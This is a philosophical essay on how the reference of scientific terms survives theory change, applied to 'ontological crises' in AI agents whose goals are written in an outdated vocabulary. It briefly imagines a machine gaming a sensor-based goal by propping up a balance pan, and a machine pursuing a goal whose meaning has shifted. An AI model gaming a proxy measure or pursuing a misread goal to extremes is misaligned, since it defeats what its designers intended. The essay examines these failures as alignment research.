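# What a goal term refers to after a change of theory: lessons from mass, phlogiston, caloric and the electron

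## The question: what does a goal mean once the theory behind it is gone?

Some scientific words outlive the theories in which they began. Physicists still speak of mass and electrons, although they have dropped much of what Isaac Newton held about mass and what J. J. Thomson held about electrons. Scientists abandoned other words, such as phlogiston and caloric, along with their theories. For more than sixty years, philosophers have disputed what such words referred to before the theory changed, and what the surviving ones refer to afterward. The same problem arises in practice in artificial intelligence. An artificial agent's goal has to be stated in terms that come from some picture of the world, and a capable agent may replace that picture with a better one.

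Imagine that engineers used the science of about 1780 to build a machine with two goals, "keep the mass in this chamber low" and "fill these jars with dephlogisticated air". For years it does both jobs well. It pumps gas out of the chamber, and it fills the jars with the gas given off when it heats the red calx of mercury (mercuric oxide). It also runs experiments and revises its theory to fit the results, until it arrives at present-day physics and chemistry. Both goals are still in its memory in their original wording, but the new theory has no phlogiston, and it includes something called mass that is not quite the quantity Newton described.

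### The machine's parts

The machine predicts the results of its actions with a *world model*, a representation of what exists and how it behaves. In the old model, a state of the world is a list of the position, velocity and Newtonian mass of every body and the amount of phlogiston in every sample of air. The model's *ontology* is the set of things and properties that such a list can include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* quotes the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who described an ontology as an attempt to answer the question "What is the world really made of?"

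The goals enter through a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible state a number, higher for states the agent prefers. For this machine it might be

U(s) = a·J(s) − b·M(s)

where J(s) is the number of jars that hold air with next to no phlogiston in state s, M(s) is the Newtonian mass inside the chamber, and a and b are positive weights. To choose an action, the machine works out from its world model how probable each resulting state is, multiplies each probability by the state's utility, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. In this design the goal sits apart from the model, and one could apparently swap in any other goal; whether that holds in general is the subject of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

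*Theory change* is the replacement of one theory by another that posits different things or properties. For the machine, this means replacing its old lists with lists that have different entries. U was a rule for the old lists, so it has no value for a state whose description includes electrons, oxygen molecules and relativistic energies, and no phlogiston. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this situation an ontological crisis, and it is now a research problem. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep some region at a fixed temperature, which it evaluates through the motion of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. A page on the discussion site LessWrong extends the term to people, such as a believer who loses faith in God and finds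 that old aims no longer make sense.

One way around the difficulty is to write the goal in terms of the machine's own inputs. "Keep the reading of this balance low" keeps its meaning through any change in physics, because the set of possible readings stays the same. De Blanc considers this option and rejects it. Engineers care about what happens in the chamber, and the reading is only a proxy for that. A machine with a goal about readings could meet it just as well by propping up the pan. So the goal has to be about the world, which means a change of theory can again make its meaning unclear.

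For a goal to be about the world, its words must stand for something in the world. *Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing or kind it stands for, which is called its *referent*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) counts concepts, mental maps and pictures among the things that can refer, so it is reasonable to ask what a symbol in a machine's memory refers to. A *goal term* is any word or internal symbol used to state an agent's goal. A word can lack a referent and still follow the same grammar as a word that has one, as "Santa Claus" and "Barack Obama" show.

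### Four words and what became of them

Chemists following Johann Joachim Becher and Georg Ernst Stahl believed that combustible bodies contained a fire-like substance, phlogiston, and released it when they burned. In 1774 Joseph Priestley made a gas in which a candle burned with unusual vigour. He called it dephlogisticated air because he thought it was air without its phlogiston, which could therefore absorb a great deal more. Since Antoine Lavoisier, chemists have held that burning bodies take up oxygen from the air and that phlogiston does not exist. They agree that the gas in Priestley's vessel was oxygen, but this does not settle whether his term "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen.

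Caloric was supposed to be a weightless fluid whose parts repelled one another and which flowed from hotter bodies to colder ones. In the 1790s Count Rumford observed that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring continued, which is hard to explain if the metal held a fixed amount of fluid. By the middle of the nineteenth century physicists treated heat as energy being transferred from one body to another, and on this view a body does not, strictly speaking, contain heat.

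George Johnstone Stoney introduced the word "electron" in 1891 for a unit quantity of electricity. Thomson discovered the particles we now call electrons in 1897, called them corpuscles, and later pictured them inside a sphere of positive charge. Physicists applied Stoney's word to Thomson's particles and kept using it when they discarded the sphere. They now describe the electron as an elementary particle with a wave-like character that Thomson did not foresee.

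In Newtonian physics, mass is an intrinsic property of a body that measures how strongly the body resists changes to its motion. It changes only when the body gains or loses a part. In relativity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy*, a body at rest that absorbs energy E gains mass E/c², where c is the speed of light, even though it gains no new part.

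The changes were of different kinds, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought some went very deep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, one of his examples was the change from Priestley's chemistry to Lavoisier's, in which the two sides used different concepts and methods and worked on different problems. If that is right, we can't assume that the machine's new theory has a counterpart for every term in its old one.

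### Referent, computation and intention

"What does the goal mean now?" combines at least three questions: what the goal term refers to, what the machine's decision procedure computes after the change, and what the engineers meant. People who agree on one can disagree on the others.

Suppose the program counts a jar as full of dephlogisticated air when the jar's entry for phlogiston is below some small threshold, and treats a missing entry as zero. Under the new model every entry for phlogiston is missing, so every jar of gas passes. That includes a jar of nitrogen, which the old chemists called *phlogisticated* air because they thought it could take up no more phlogiston. The machine gives the jar of nitrogen full marks and puts out the furnace. This result depends on how a programmer handled missing data and doesn't show what "dephlogisticated air" refers to. With a different default, the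 machine would have given every jar zero marks.

The other goal has the same gap, but it is less obvious. The new model has an entry labeled "mass" for each particle, so the old code finds those entries and runs without an error. It now adds up whatever has the matching label. The match may be a good one, but the program would have used the entry in the same way if someone had put the label on the wrong column.

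A term can also refer to something other than what the engineers meant. The philosopher David Kaplan imagined a speaker who points, without turning round, at the wall where his picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap usually hangs, and says that it shows one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Someone has replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, the American politician. Kaplan concluded that the speaker has said something false about the picture of Agnew, although he had Carnap in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Alex Radulescu instead accepts that the speaker's "that" refers to the picture of Carnap, while most others who tie reference to intentions look for ways to limit which intentions count.

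The engineers' intention can't by itself settle what the goal refers to, because they formed it in the same vocabulary as the goal. When they thought "we want dephlogisticated air in the jars", they were thinking in terms of phlogiston, so we would still have to ask what their thought referred to. They may also have had a further purpose that they could state without the theory. Perhaps the jars were for patients who had trouble breathing. The purpose "help these patients breathe" largely survives the chemical revolution, and we could infer from it what the engineers should be glad to get. It would not follow that "dephlogisticated air" had meant "whatever helps these patients breathe", and a machine given only the written goal would have no access to the purpose behind it.

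An account of reference tells us, at most, what a term refers to. Even if everyone came to agree that "dephlogisticated air" had referred to oxygen all along, the program that reads a missing entry as zero would still give nitrogen the maximum score.

### Four questions for any account

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what fixes the referent of a scientific term. The following questions bring out the differences that matter for goal terms.

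1. Does the term still pick out anything after the theory has changed?
2. Does it pick out one thing or several?
3. Does the account leave room for a term to have failed to refer?
4. Are the facts that settle the matter available to the agent when its theory changes?

Whether old scientific terms refer to anything matters for goals written today. Hilary Putnam, a philosopher who defended scientific realism early in his career, warned of what he called a disastrous "meta-induction": if the terms of past science turned out not to refer, then by the same pattern the terms of present science will turn out not to refer either. Engineers who write a goal in today's vocabulary would then be in no better position than the engineers of 1780. Practical success is not much comfort. The imagined machine filled its jars with the right gas for years, and phlogiston and caloric both appear on the list that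 Larry Laudan, a critic of realism, drew up in 1981 of theories that succeeded for a time but were false.

Mass is the clearest example of a term that might pick out several things. In Newton's physics, the mass of the chamber's contents is the sum of the masses of the parts. In relativity these are two different quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two identical vessels holding the same amount of the same gas, one near absolute zero and the other at 500 °C. They have the same mass in Newton's theory, but in Einstein's the hot one is heavier, because the energy of the moving molecules counts towards the mass of the whole. For a kilogram of helium the difference is only about 27 billionths of a gram. Even so, chilling the chamber would help a machine whose goal is to minimise the mass of the whole, but not one whose goal is to minimise the sum of the particles' masses.

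Annihilation makes the two differ much more. When an electron meets a positron, its antiparticle, the pair can turn into two photons, each with zero mass. If this happens inside a chamber with perfectly mirrored walls, the sum of the particles' masses drops by the whole mass of the pair, while the mass of the contents taken together stays the same. Another candidate, "relativistic mass", grows with a body's speed relative to the observer, so a chamber on a moving cart has more of it than the same chamber at rest. While the machine has only a pump, the choice between candidates makes no practical difference, because they all fall when gas leaves the chamber. They diverge when the machine has the means to pursue its goal to extremes.

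An account of reference is too generous if it leaves no room for terms that refer to nothing. Suppose a term referred to whatever causes the phenomena that led people to coin it. Burning has causes, so "phlogiston" would refer to something, and so would any other word coined to explain something that really happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a standing objection that such rules make successful reference inevitable. An engineer would want a goal term to be able to lack a referent, because it may then be sensible for the machine to stop and ask, and a rule that supplies a referent for every term would never prompt it to. A rule can also be too strict. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) points out that if each term's referent depends on the whole theory around it, then a theory that misdescribes the world leaves all of its terms without referents.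 "Mass" would then refer to nothing, like "phlogiston", and the machine would stop and ask after every correction to its physics.

Philosophers have discussed availability less than the other three, and it may be the hardest to satisfy for an agent that has to act. When its model changes, the machine has only its old and new models, its code, its stored measurements and whatever notes the engineers left. A correct account could still make the answer depend on things the machine doesn't have, such as Priestley's laboratory, the thoughts of engineers who have since died, or the physics of the next century.

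Historians of science have the easier task of looking back, but hindsight causes trouble even for them. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objected in 2006 that defenders of realism use present theory both to pick out what made a past theory successful and to pick out what it got right, so the two are bound to agree. Stathis Psillos replied that one can find the sources of a theory's success without looking at what replaced it. Whoever is right, the judgement that "dephlogisticated air" was oxygen all along relies on the chemistry of oxygen, and present theories, according to Hesse's "principle of no privilege", are as open to radical change as past ones were.

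In the early and middle twentieth century, some physicists, including Richard Feynman, wrote "m" for relativistic mass, the quantity that grows with speed. Physicists have since largely abandoned that usage and now use "mass" for the quantity that is the same for every observer, although special relativity itself did not change. A machine revising its physics could therefore match its old goal term to a different quantity depending on whether it learned from Feynman's lectures in 1963 or from a current textbook.

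## Reference by description, and the challenge from Kuhn and Feyerabend, to 1970

Chemists of the 1770s could identify phlogiston only by describing what they took it to do. Under the simplest account of reference, the *description theory*, a term refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. For a scientific term, that description comes from the theory that introduced it.

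The logical positivists, philosophers and scientists who gathered in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, at first wanted these descriptions to contain only words for what people can observe. Sankey (2000), in *The language of science*, describes how they gave this up. Carnap showed in 1936 that even "fragile" cannot be defined this way, because a glass that nobody strikes can be fragile without showing it. He settled for partial rules, such as "if someone strikes a glass and it breaks, it is fragile", which leave the word undefined for glasses that nobody strikes. By the mid-1950s positivists accepted that some theoretical terms get their meaning only through links with other theoretical terms. If terms get their meaning this way, revising a theory may change what its words mean.

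### From a theory to a definition

David Lewis, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), gave the description theory its standard form, building on work by Frank Ramsey and Carnap. He dropped the requirement that theoretical terms be defined using observation words. He needed only to distinguish the terms that a new theory introduces from the terms that people already understood.

Take a toy theory of phlogiston with two laws. Every combustible body contains phlogiston and gives it off to the air when it burns. A sample of air can hold only a limited amount of phlogiston, and a flame goes out once the air around it is full. The only new word here is "phlogiston". Join the two laws with an "and" to make one sentence, and write it as

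T(phlogiston)

Now put a variable in place of the word. The result, T(x), is a condition that a thing may or may not meet: every combustible body contains x and gives it off when it burns, and so on. Ramsey's step was to put "there is something such that" in front:

∃x T(x)

This *Ramsey sentence* has all the consequences that the original theory had for flames, air and anything else the old vocabulary describes, but it doesn't contain the word "phlogiston". A chemist can work out from either version that a candle in a small sealed jar will go out before it runs out of wax.

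To connect the word with the condition, Carnap added a conditional:

∃x T(x) → T(phlogiston)

If anything meets the condition, phlogiston does. Carnap treated the Ramsey sentence as the factual part of the theory and the conditional as a rule of meaning. Lewis thought the rule left too much open. If nothing meets the condition, it is silent about what "phlogiston" names, although we would all say that the word names nothing. If several things meet the condition, the word names one of them and nothing determines which. Suppose burning bodies gave off two fluids, always together, and air filled up with both at the same moment. Each fluid would meet the condition. In a case like this, Lewis preferred to say that "phlogiston" names neither fluid, so he wrote the definition as

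phlogiston = ιx T(x)

where ιx means "the one and only x such that". The word names the thing that meets the condition if exactly one thing does, and otherwise it names nothing.

The method also works for theories that introduce several new terms at once. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, imagines a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and then describes what each of them did. The listeners know nothing about X, Y and Z except what they learn from the story. If they then find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they can deduce who X, Y and Z are, with no further decision to make.

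His scientific example is a theory that posits hormones of unknown composition and describes them by the cells that secrete them and the reactions they regulate. If later biochemistry implies that certain compounds, and only those, fit the description, it follows that the hormones are those compounds. This would be the ideal outcome for a goal term. A machine told to keep a hormone's level steady could learn biochemistry, deduce which compound its instructions had referred to, and continue to follow them.

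### When nothing satisfies the description

That deduction works only if the old theory is true. Burning bodies give off nothing that obeys the two toy laws, so nothing satisfies T(x) and "phlogiston" names nothing. Lewis accepted this result for phlogiston. But under the same rule, one false clause in the defining description is enough to leave even a word that scientists kept without a referent. If Thomson's sphere of positive charge was ever part of the description that defined "electron", nothing satisfied that description, and the physicists who accepted it were not talking about electrons.

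To repair this, Lewis returns to the detective story. Suppose the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when in fact it was 11:37. Strictly speaking, the story is true of nobody, but no listener would conclude that X, Y and Z don't exist. So Lewis lets the names refer to the people who come nearest to satisfying the story, provided they come near enough and nobody else comes equally near. If there is a tie, the names again refer to nothing.

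Lewis remarked that nearness of this sort is hard to analyze but easy to understand. That seems right for a mistake about the time of day, but it's less clear for phlogiston. If we reverse the direction of travel in both toy laws, every combustible body takes up x from the air when it burns, and a flame goes out once the air around it has too little x left. Oxygen satisfies the reversed laws. One could call the reversal a single small correction, from "gives off" to "takes up", or object that the corrected theory contradicts the original about every fire. Lewis thought that phlogiston theory comes nowhere near being true of anything, but he offered no measure of nearness from which that would follow.

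The choice matters for the machine. If "phlogiston" names oxygen, then "dephlogisticated air", read as air without phlogiston, is air without oxygen, and the machine should fill its jars with nitrogen. But one could treat "dephlogisticated air" as a name with its own description: the gas that comes off heated red calx of mercury, makes a candle burn with unusual vigour, and contains no phlogiston. Oxygen comes closest to fitting that description. So even with the same repair and the same chemistry, the gas that should go in the jars depends on which term is repaired.

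### Which claims define the word?

Lewis suggested two ways to let a theory's terms refer even if the theory is partly wrong. In 1970 he proposed weakening the theory in advance, so that whatever nearly satisfied the original would fully satisfy the weaker version. In 1972, when he treated everyday beliefs about the mind as a theory, he required the referents to satisfy only most of those beliefs. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, objects that it is hard to count the claims in a theory, that "more than half" is an arbitrary threshold, and that some claims surely matter more than others.

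Papineau sorts the accepted claims about a term into those that definitely help to define it, those that definitely don't, and those for which nothing settles the matter. In his illustration, the definition of "atom" definitely includes the claims that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that different kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios. Whether it also includes the claim that atoms have nuclei may be unsettled. This usually doesn't affect what the term refers to. If only one kind of thing satisfies the definite claims, and that kind also satisfies the unsettled ones, the term refers to it however anyone might settle them. The things that satisfy the chemical claims do have nuclei, so "atom" refers to the same things whether or not its definition mentions nuclei.

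Papineau treats the sorting of claims into these groups as an empirical question about how people use the word. One could ask people what they would say if a given claim turned out to be false. If they are sure they would say "then there are no atoms", the claim helps to define "atom". Engineers could record their own answers to such questions for a machine, but only for the discoveries they had thought to ask about.

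The harm comes when a discovery shows that only some of the claims that everyone had expected to be true together are true. Scientists once thought that electricity and caloric were both fluids, then found that neither is. Their earlier usage did not settle whether being a fluid was part of either definition. We now say that electricity exists and caloric does not, and Papineau can find no principle behind the difference. He suspects that theorists who wanted to appear as the heirs of a tradition kept its word, while those who wanted to break with it announced that the old thing did not exist. In other cases the definite claims fit more than one thing. His examples are "gene", which fits several kinds of stretch of DNA, and "mass".

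If this is right, an agent that makes such a discovery has no further fact to find about what its goal term refers to. Somebody has to decide how to use the word from then on. Scientists can decide by temperament, since their physics is the same whether or not they keep using the word "electricity". But when a machine's goal contains the word, the decision determines whether the machine keeps working.

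### Feyerabend and Kuhn

Lewis's construction assumes that the surrounding words, such as "air" and "burn", keep their meanings while we look for whatever satisfies the description of phlogiston. Eight years earlier, Feyerabend (1962) had argued in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* that a sufficiently deep change of theory alters the meaning of every such word.

He attacked two principles that he found in the leading accounts of science. The first was *deducibility*. Ernest Nagel held that one science is reduced to another when its laws follow logically from the other's assumptions, and Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain something is to deduce it. The second was *meaning invariance*, the principle that the main terms of the older theory keep their meanings throughout.

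Feyerabend objects to deducibility because requiring it would hinder the testing of theories. If an older theory has to follow from its successor, all the successful theories in a domain must be consistent with one another. But a theory as comprehensive as Newton's affects what its users expect and even what they experience, so it may be impossible to refute with facts alone. To test it, scientists need a second theory that fits the known facts but contradicts the first, and the consistency requirement would rule that second theory out.

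His case against constant meaning rests on the view that a term's meaning depends on how people have incorporated it into a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* credits him with perhaps the most explicit statement of this view. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton 2017) collects the passages in which he draws the consequence for theory change. Some of the principles that gave the old terms their meaning are inconsistent with the new theory, so scientists who adopt it give up those principles, and the old meanings with them.

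Temperature is one of Feyerabend's main examples. In thermodynamics, heat never passes by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. In the kinetic theory, which describes the motions of molecules, it sometimes does, though the chance is minute for bodies of everyday size. So nothing definable in the kinetic theory obeys the strict law associated with the thermodynamic concept of temperature. Feyerabend concluded that the two concepts are *incommensurable*, meaning that one cannot be fully translated into the terms of the other.

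Feyerabend applied this to observation words too. Someone with no theory of electricity can see a voltmeter's needle move but can't tell that the instrument indicates voltage. Likewise, the imagined machine would need a theory to determine what its balance measures.

In the same year Kuhn made a similar claim about mass in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Physicists derive what look like Newton's laws from Einstein's by considering only speeds far below that of light. Kuhn denied that the results are Newton's laws, because the "mass" in them is still Einstein's, which is convertible with energy, whereas Newton's is conserved. In a passage that Norton quotes, he wrote that the "physical referents" of the two concepts are "by no means identical". He insisted that we must not take them to be the same even at low speeds, where both can be measured in the same way. He also argued that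 fixed position was part of what Copernicus's opponents meant by "earth", so those who called him mad for saying that the earth moved were not simply wrong.

### Same word, same thing?

A word's meaning can differ between speakers while its referent stays the same. In Norton's example, Jews may describe Jerusalem as the city of the Temple, Christians as the city where Jesus, the son of God, died on the cross, and Muslims as the city from which Mohammed, God's true prophet, ascended to heaven. The beliefs behind these descriptions contradict one another, but all three groups are talking about the same city. In 1967, Israel Scheffler used this distinction to limit the damage from Kuhn's and Feyerabend's arguments. He argued that even if a term's meaning varies from theory to theory, its referent may be more stable.

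Giving up a theory also doesn't have to change what its words mean. Papineau points out that we still use "phlogiston" with its old definition whenever we say there is no phlogiston. On this view, the inconsistency that Feyerabend found between old principles and new theories shows at most that nothing satisfies the old description exactly. But by 1965 Feyerabend counted it as a change of meaning if, according to the new theory, the old concepts apply to nothing.

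Lewis was less sure than either of them. If a word's meaning changed with every revision of the theory, two physicists who disagreed about the exact value of a constant would mean different things by the same word, which seems absurd. If the word kept its original definition, a historian of physics would know more than a working physicist about what "electron" means. He thought one could defend either position by accepting some unwelcome consequences, and he hoped for a position in between that he could not describe.

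The referent matters most for a goal. If "mass" acquired a new meaning but still stood for the same quantity, the machine would still have the same thing to minimize. Kuhn, however, had said that the referents differ, so a reply to him must give a reason to think that the referent stayed the same, beyond showing that a term's meaning can change without its referent changing.

Norton argues that whether a small error in a description changes the referent depends on how closely the possible referents are packed. Suppose that each coin in a bag weighs about five grams and that together they weigh 51 grams. We conclude that there are ten coins, not 10.2, because the number of coins must be whole. The possible referents are *sparse*, so the small error doesn't change which one we pick out. Mathematical functions are *dense*, so the slightest change to a function's definition gives either a different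 function or none. For example, y = x and y = sin x have almost the same values close to zero, but they are different functions.

Norton then compares temperature in thermodynamics and statistical physics. In both, temperature determines whether two bodies in thermal contact will remain as they are. Thermodynamics assigns a body in equilibrium at temperature T a fixed energy. In statistical physics, its energy E fluctuates, with a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. For a body of everyday size, the fluctuations are too small to detect, and the average energy matches the fixed value from thermodynamics. No other related quantity could play the role of temperature. Norton concludes that the two theories refer to the same thing and that thermodynamics is slightly wrong about it.

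I find this persuasive for temperature.

His parallel argument about mass is weaker. He notes that both theories assign the moon the same mass at low speeds, and that this mass enters into nearly identical laws. But two neighbouring quantities that happened to coincide at low speeds would show the same agreement. Relativity does have more than one quantity that could be called "mass", which is why the word is on Papineau's list of terms that fit more than one thing. Norton expects the dispute to continue because realists about science will find the candidates sparse and antirealists will find them dense. The contrast between temperature and mass suggests that physics can settle part of the dispute, term by term.

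### The machine's goals under a description

Suppose the engineers of 1780 had replaced the word "phlogiston" in the goal with Lewis's definition. The machine would then have to count the jars of air that hold next to none of the one and only x such that T(x). Once it has learned modern chemistry, it believes that there is no such x, and the count depends on the logical form of the test for each jar. If the test is "there is exactly one such x, and this jar holds next to none of it", every jar fails. If the test is "it is not the case both that there is exactly one such x and that this jar holds more than a trace of it", every jar passes, including the jars of nitrogen. The programmer's defaults for missing data produced the same two results. In both cases the goal no longer favours one gas over another, so the machine has no reason to go on heating calx. The other half of its utility function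 takes over, and it spends its time on the pump.

If the engineers adopt Lewis's repair, the goal term refers to whatever comes closest to fitting its original description, provided that it fits well enough and nothing else fits equally well. So if two relativistic quantities fit Newton's description of mass equally well, "mass" refers to nothing and the machine stops pumping, which is odd because pumping gas out of the chamber would lower both quantities.

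The description theory handles failure of reference well. It implies, with no special provision, that "phlogiston" refers to nothing, which would tell the machine when to stop and ask. On the strict version, a term hardly ever survives a change of theory, because scientists seldom replace a theory that was right in every detail. With the repair, a term will often survive, but nobody can say how often without a measure of nearness. On both versions, a term always refers to one thing or to nothing, never to several things.

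Availability to the agent is only a partial strength of reference by description. The description is in the machine's memory, and its new model is its best guide to what satisfies the description, but the machine has to keep the old theory after adopting a new one. An agent that overwrites its model as it learns would erase the definition of its own goal. The machine also has to interpret the other words in the description. T(x) contains the word "air", and modern chemistry treats air as a mixture of gases, so the machine has to settle what "air" refers to before it can look for x. If theory change went as deep as Feyerabend thought, the machine would have no words with fixed meanings to start from. Finally, neither theory contains a measure of nearness or a list of the claims that define each term. The engineers would have to supply these in advance, before they knew which discovery would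 make them matter.

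## The causal-historical theory, from 1970

Many people who use the name "Feynman" know only that he was a famous physicist who worked at Caltech. That description also fits his colleague Murray Gell-Mann, so the description theory implies that these people refer to neither man when they use the name. In lectures he gave in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that they do refer to Feynman, even though they don't know much about him. False beliefs raise a similar problem for the theory. Suppose someone believes nothing about Columbus except that he was the first European to set foot in the New World. That description probably fits some Norse sailor, but the speaker's false belief is about Columbus, not the sailor.

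Hoefer and Martí, in *Realism, Reference & Perspective*, extend both arguments to scientific words. When Europeans first named platinum, what they believed about it was also true of palladium, but the metal they had was platinum, and they meant to name that metal. A word can also refer to something even when most of the important beliefs about it are false. The first people to study the dinosaur Megalosaurus thought it was an amphibious, four-footed animal up to 22 metres long, but it lived on land, walked on its hind legs and grew to about 6 metres.

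### Naming and borrowing

Kripke's alternative, the *causal-historical theory*, has two steps. First, somebody names a thing by pointing at it or describing it, which Kripke compared to a baptism. Other speakers then pick up the name from those who were present and pass it on. Each of them need only intend to refer to whatever the previous speaker referred to, even if they have forgotten, or never knew, how the first speaker singled the thing out. Raatikainen (2007) stresses in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science* that the "causal" part of the theory is this chain from speaker to speaker. The theory doesn't require the thing itself to have affected the person who named it.

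A speaker names a kind of stuff by picking out a sample, and the name then applies to everything of the same kind. Kripke's best-known example is gold. Suppose that people long ago attached the word to some lumps of yellow metal. They knew nothing about atoms, but the lumps consisted, apart from impurities, of atoms with 79 protons, and on Kripke's view the word has applied to stuff made of such atoms ever since. Fool's gold was never gold, even when people mistook it for gold, and a little of it among the first samples would not have changed what the word referred to. Kripke thought we might even discover that gold is blue and only looks yellow because of an optical illusion.

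Hilary Putnam (1973) supported a similar view with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a long, complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In ordinary conditions XYZ looks and behaves like water, and the people of Twin Earth call it "water". Putnam held that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O. He then considered both planets in 1750, when nobody on either knew what their "water" consisted of. A speaker on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same beliefs about what they called "water" and still have been talking about different liquids.

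Putnam also pointed out a division of linguistic labour. Most people who use a word like "gold" can't test for gold and rely on the few who can. *Externalism*, the view that a speaker's surroundings and other people help determine what the speaker's words mean, has since won wide acceptance. A philosopher quoted in the New Statesman (2025) says, "We're all externalists now." Philosophers of science have been more reluctant to accept the view.

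### Electrons and the benefit of the doubt

Nobody can point at an electron, so for things like this Kripke and Putnam allowed the namer to use a description, often of the form "whatever is responsible for these effects". In an example from Hoefer and Martí, Benjamin Franklin might have introduced "electricity" as a word for whatever underlies lightning and the discharges from his kite. The namer needs the description only once, to introduce the word. Later scientists can revise nearly everything they believe about electricity and still refer to what Franklin named.

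But the first description may contain a mistake. In Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, electrons travel around the nucleus on definite paths, and according to present physics nothing does that. Putnam reasoned that if Bohr's "electron" did not refer to what we call electrons, it referred to nothing, because present theory offers no other candidate. To avoid this conclusion, he proposed a *principle of the benefit of the doubt*. If a description fits nothing because of the speaker's mistaken beliefs, we should assume that the speaker would have accepted a reasonable correction to it. Bohr would surely have accepted that the particles he had in mind lack definite paths, so his word referred to electrons.

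Hoefer and Martí imagine asking J. J. Thomson about the electron in 1906. They expect that he would have said it has a definite position at every moment but no wave-like nature or intrinsic angular momentum, and that he would have doubted it had parts without ruling them out. A physicist of 1976 would have disagreed with him about position, waves and angular momentum, and would have ruled out parts. Hoefer and Martí still hold that Thomson was referring to electrons. They also point to neutrinos, which physicists for decades took to have no mass. When experiments in 1998 showed that neutrinos do have mass, nobody concluded that neutrinos had never existed.

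These examples are convincing, but "reasonable" is no easier to measure than the nearness that Lewis relied on. Putnam's principle at least makes the answer depend on what a particular person would have said, and the imagined machine could ask its engineers that while they were alive.

### Does "phlogiston" name oxygen?

Berent Enç in 1976 and Robert Nola in 1980 were among the first to object that the causal theory makes reference too easy. If a theoretical term refers to whatever is responsible for the phenomena it was introduced to explain, "phlogiston" refers to oxygen, and the chemists who denied that phlogiston exists were wrong. Some later critics concluded that the theory needs a stronger descriptive part and developed mixed accounts, known as causal descriptivism.

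Raatikainen replies that no leading defender of the causal-historical theory ever held the version under attack. Kripke never claimed that a word refers to whatever its inventors were in causal contact with, and he allowed that some names work just as the description theory says. Suppose "Jack the Ripper" means "the man who committed all or most of these murders". If each murder turned out to have a different killer, we could conclude that there was no Jack the Ripper. Raatikainen suggests that "phlogiston" similarly means roughly "the substance emitted in combustion". There is no such substance, so the word refers to nothing.

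That is the answer most people want, but it depends on which description we choose. If "phlogiston" had meant "the substance crucially involved in combustion", it would have referred to oxygen. Putnam's principle adds to the difficulty, because if we let Bohr correct the paths of his electrons, we need a reason not to let Stahl correct the direction in which phlogiston moves during burning.

Hoefer and Martí reply instead that naming is a process that may take years. After someone proposes a new entity, scientists look for ways to detect, produce or measure it, or to block its effects. Hoefer and Martí call these "epistemic handles", and they think a word has an established referential use once a community agrees on enough of them. The handles can then remain useful even if the first description turns out to be wrong. For example, physicists might find that the Higgs boson has nothing to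 do with the origin of mass, and still use its name because they can produce it in accelerators. With phlogiston, the supposed handles failed as experiments accumulated, so the word never acquired an established use. Hoefer and Martí grant that if someone had proposed in time that bodies take up phlogiston when they burn, chemists might have kept the word, and it would now refer to oxygen.

This reply fits the history better than a single act of baptism does, but Hoefer and Martí allow that before a word has an established use, it may not refer to anything definite. Even Lavoisier's "oxygen" may have gone through a period like this, since he thought he was naming the substance that produces acids. A machine that revised its chemistry during that period would have no definite fact to discover about what its goal term referred to.

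### Which kind does a sample stand for?

Every sample belongs to many kinds, so pointing at it doesn't determine which one the speaker has named. Someone who points at a Siberian tiger and says "that kind of animal" could be naming Siberian tigers, tigers, felines or mammals. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to name the animal *as* a tiger. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who defend the causal theory, conceded that the person who introduces a name must have some general category in mind, such as "animal". They added that later users don't need to know the category, so most of Kripke's theory stays intact.

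Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher worked out a fuller answer in 2000, and Schloeder's *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* quotes their definition. They say a community introduces a word by using a range of samples, a range of *foils* (things the word is not meant to apply to) and a list of properties that people can recognize. Every sample has all the properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The word refers to whatever has the inner constitution that helps cause each of these properties in every sample and that no foil has. The community assumes that such a constitution exists but doesn't have to know what it is. If there is none, the word refers to nothing.

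Natural gold atoms have 79 protons and 118 neutrons. Chemists now count any atom with 79 protons as gold, and they call atoms with different numbers of neutrons *isotopes* of the element. But all the gold that anyone handled in antiquity was the same isotope, so we can't tell from the samples alone whether the word named the element or only that isotope. Suppose the list of properties includes being heavy and being easy to hammer into sheets. The neutrons add a great deal to the weight but have almost no effect on how easily the metal can be hammered. The 79 protons help explain both properties, so they are the common cause, and by the rule "gold" refers to the element.

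Some philosophers think a namer can do without the list. Reinikainen argued in 2024 that the sample's own causal structure picks out the kind. When someone points at a cat, they perceive an animal with whiskers that hunts and looks cute, and the fact that it is a cat explains why these features occur together much better than the fact that it is a mammal. This is plausible for cats, but which features need explaining depends on what the speaker noticed, and that is close to having a list.

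### Kuhn's redubbing

In *Dubbing and Redubbing* (1990), Kuhn argued that scientists also move samples from one kind to another, and in a revolution they move many at once. He accepted that the causal theory nearly works for gold. People in most cultures have known gold and picked out much the same samples, and modern chemists changed little except the standards of purity.

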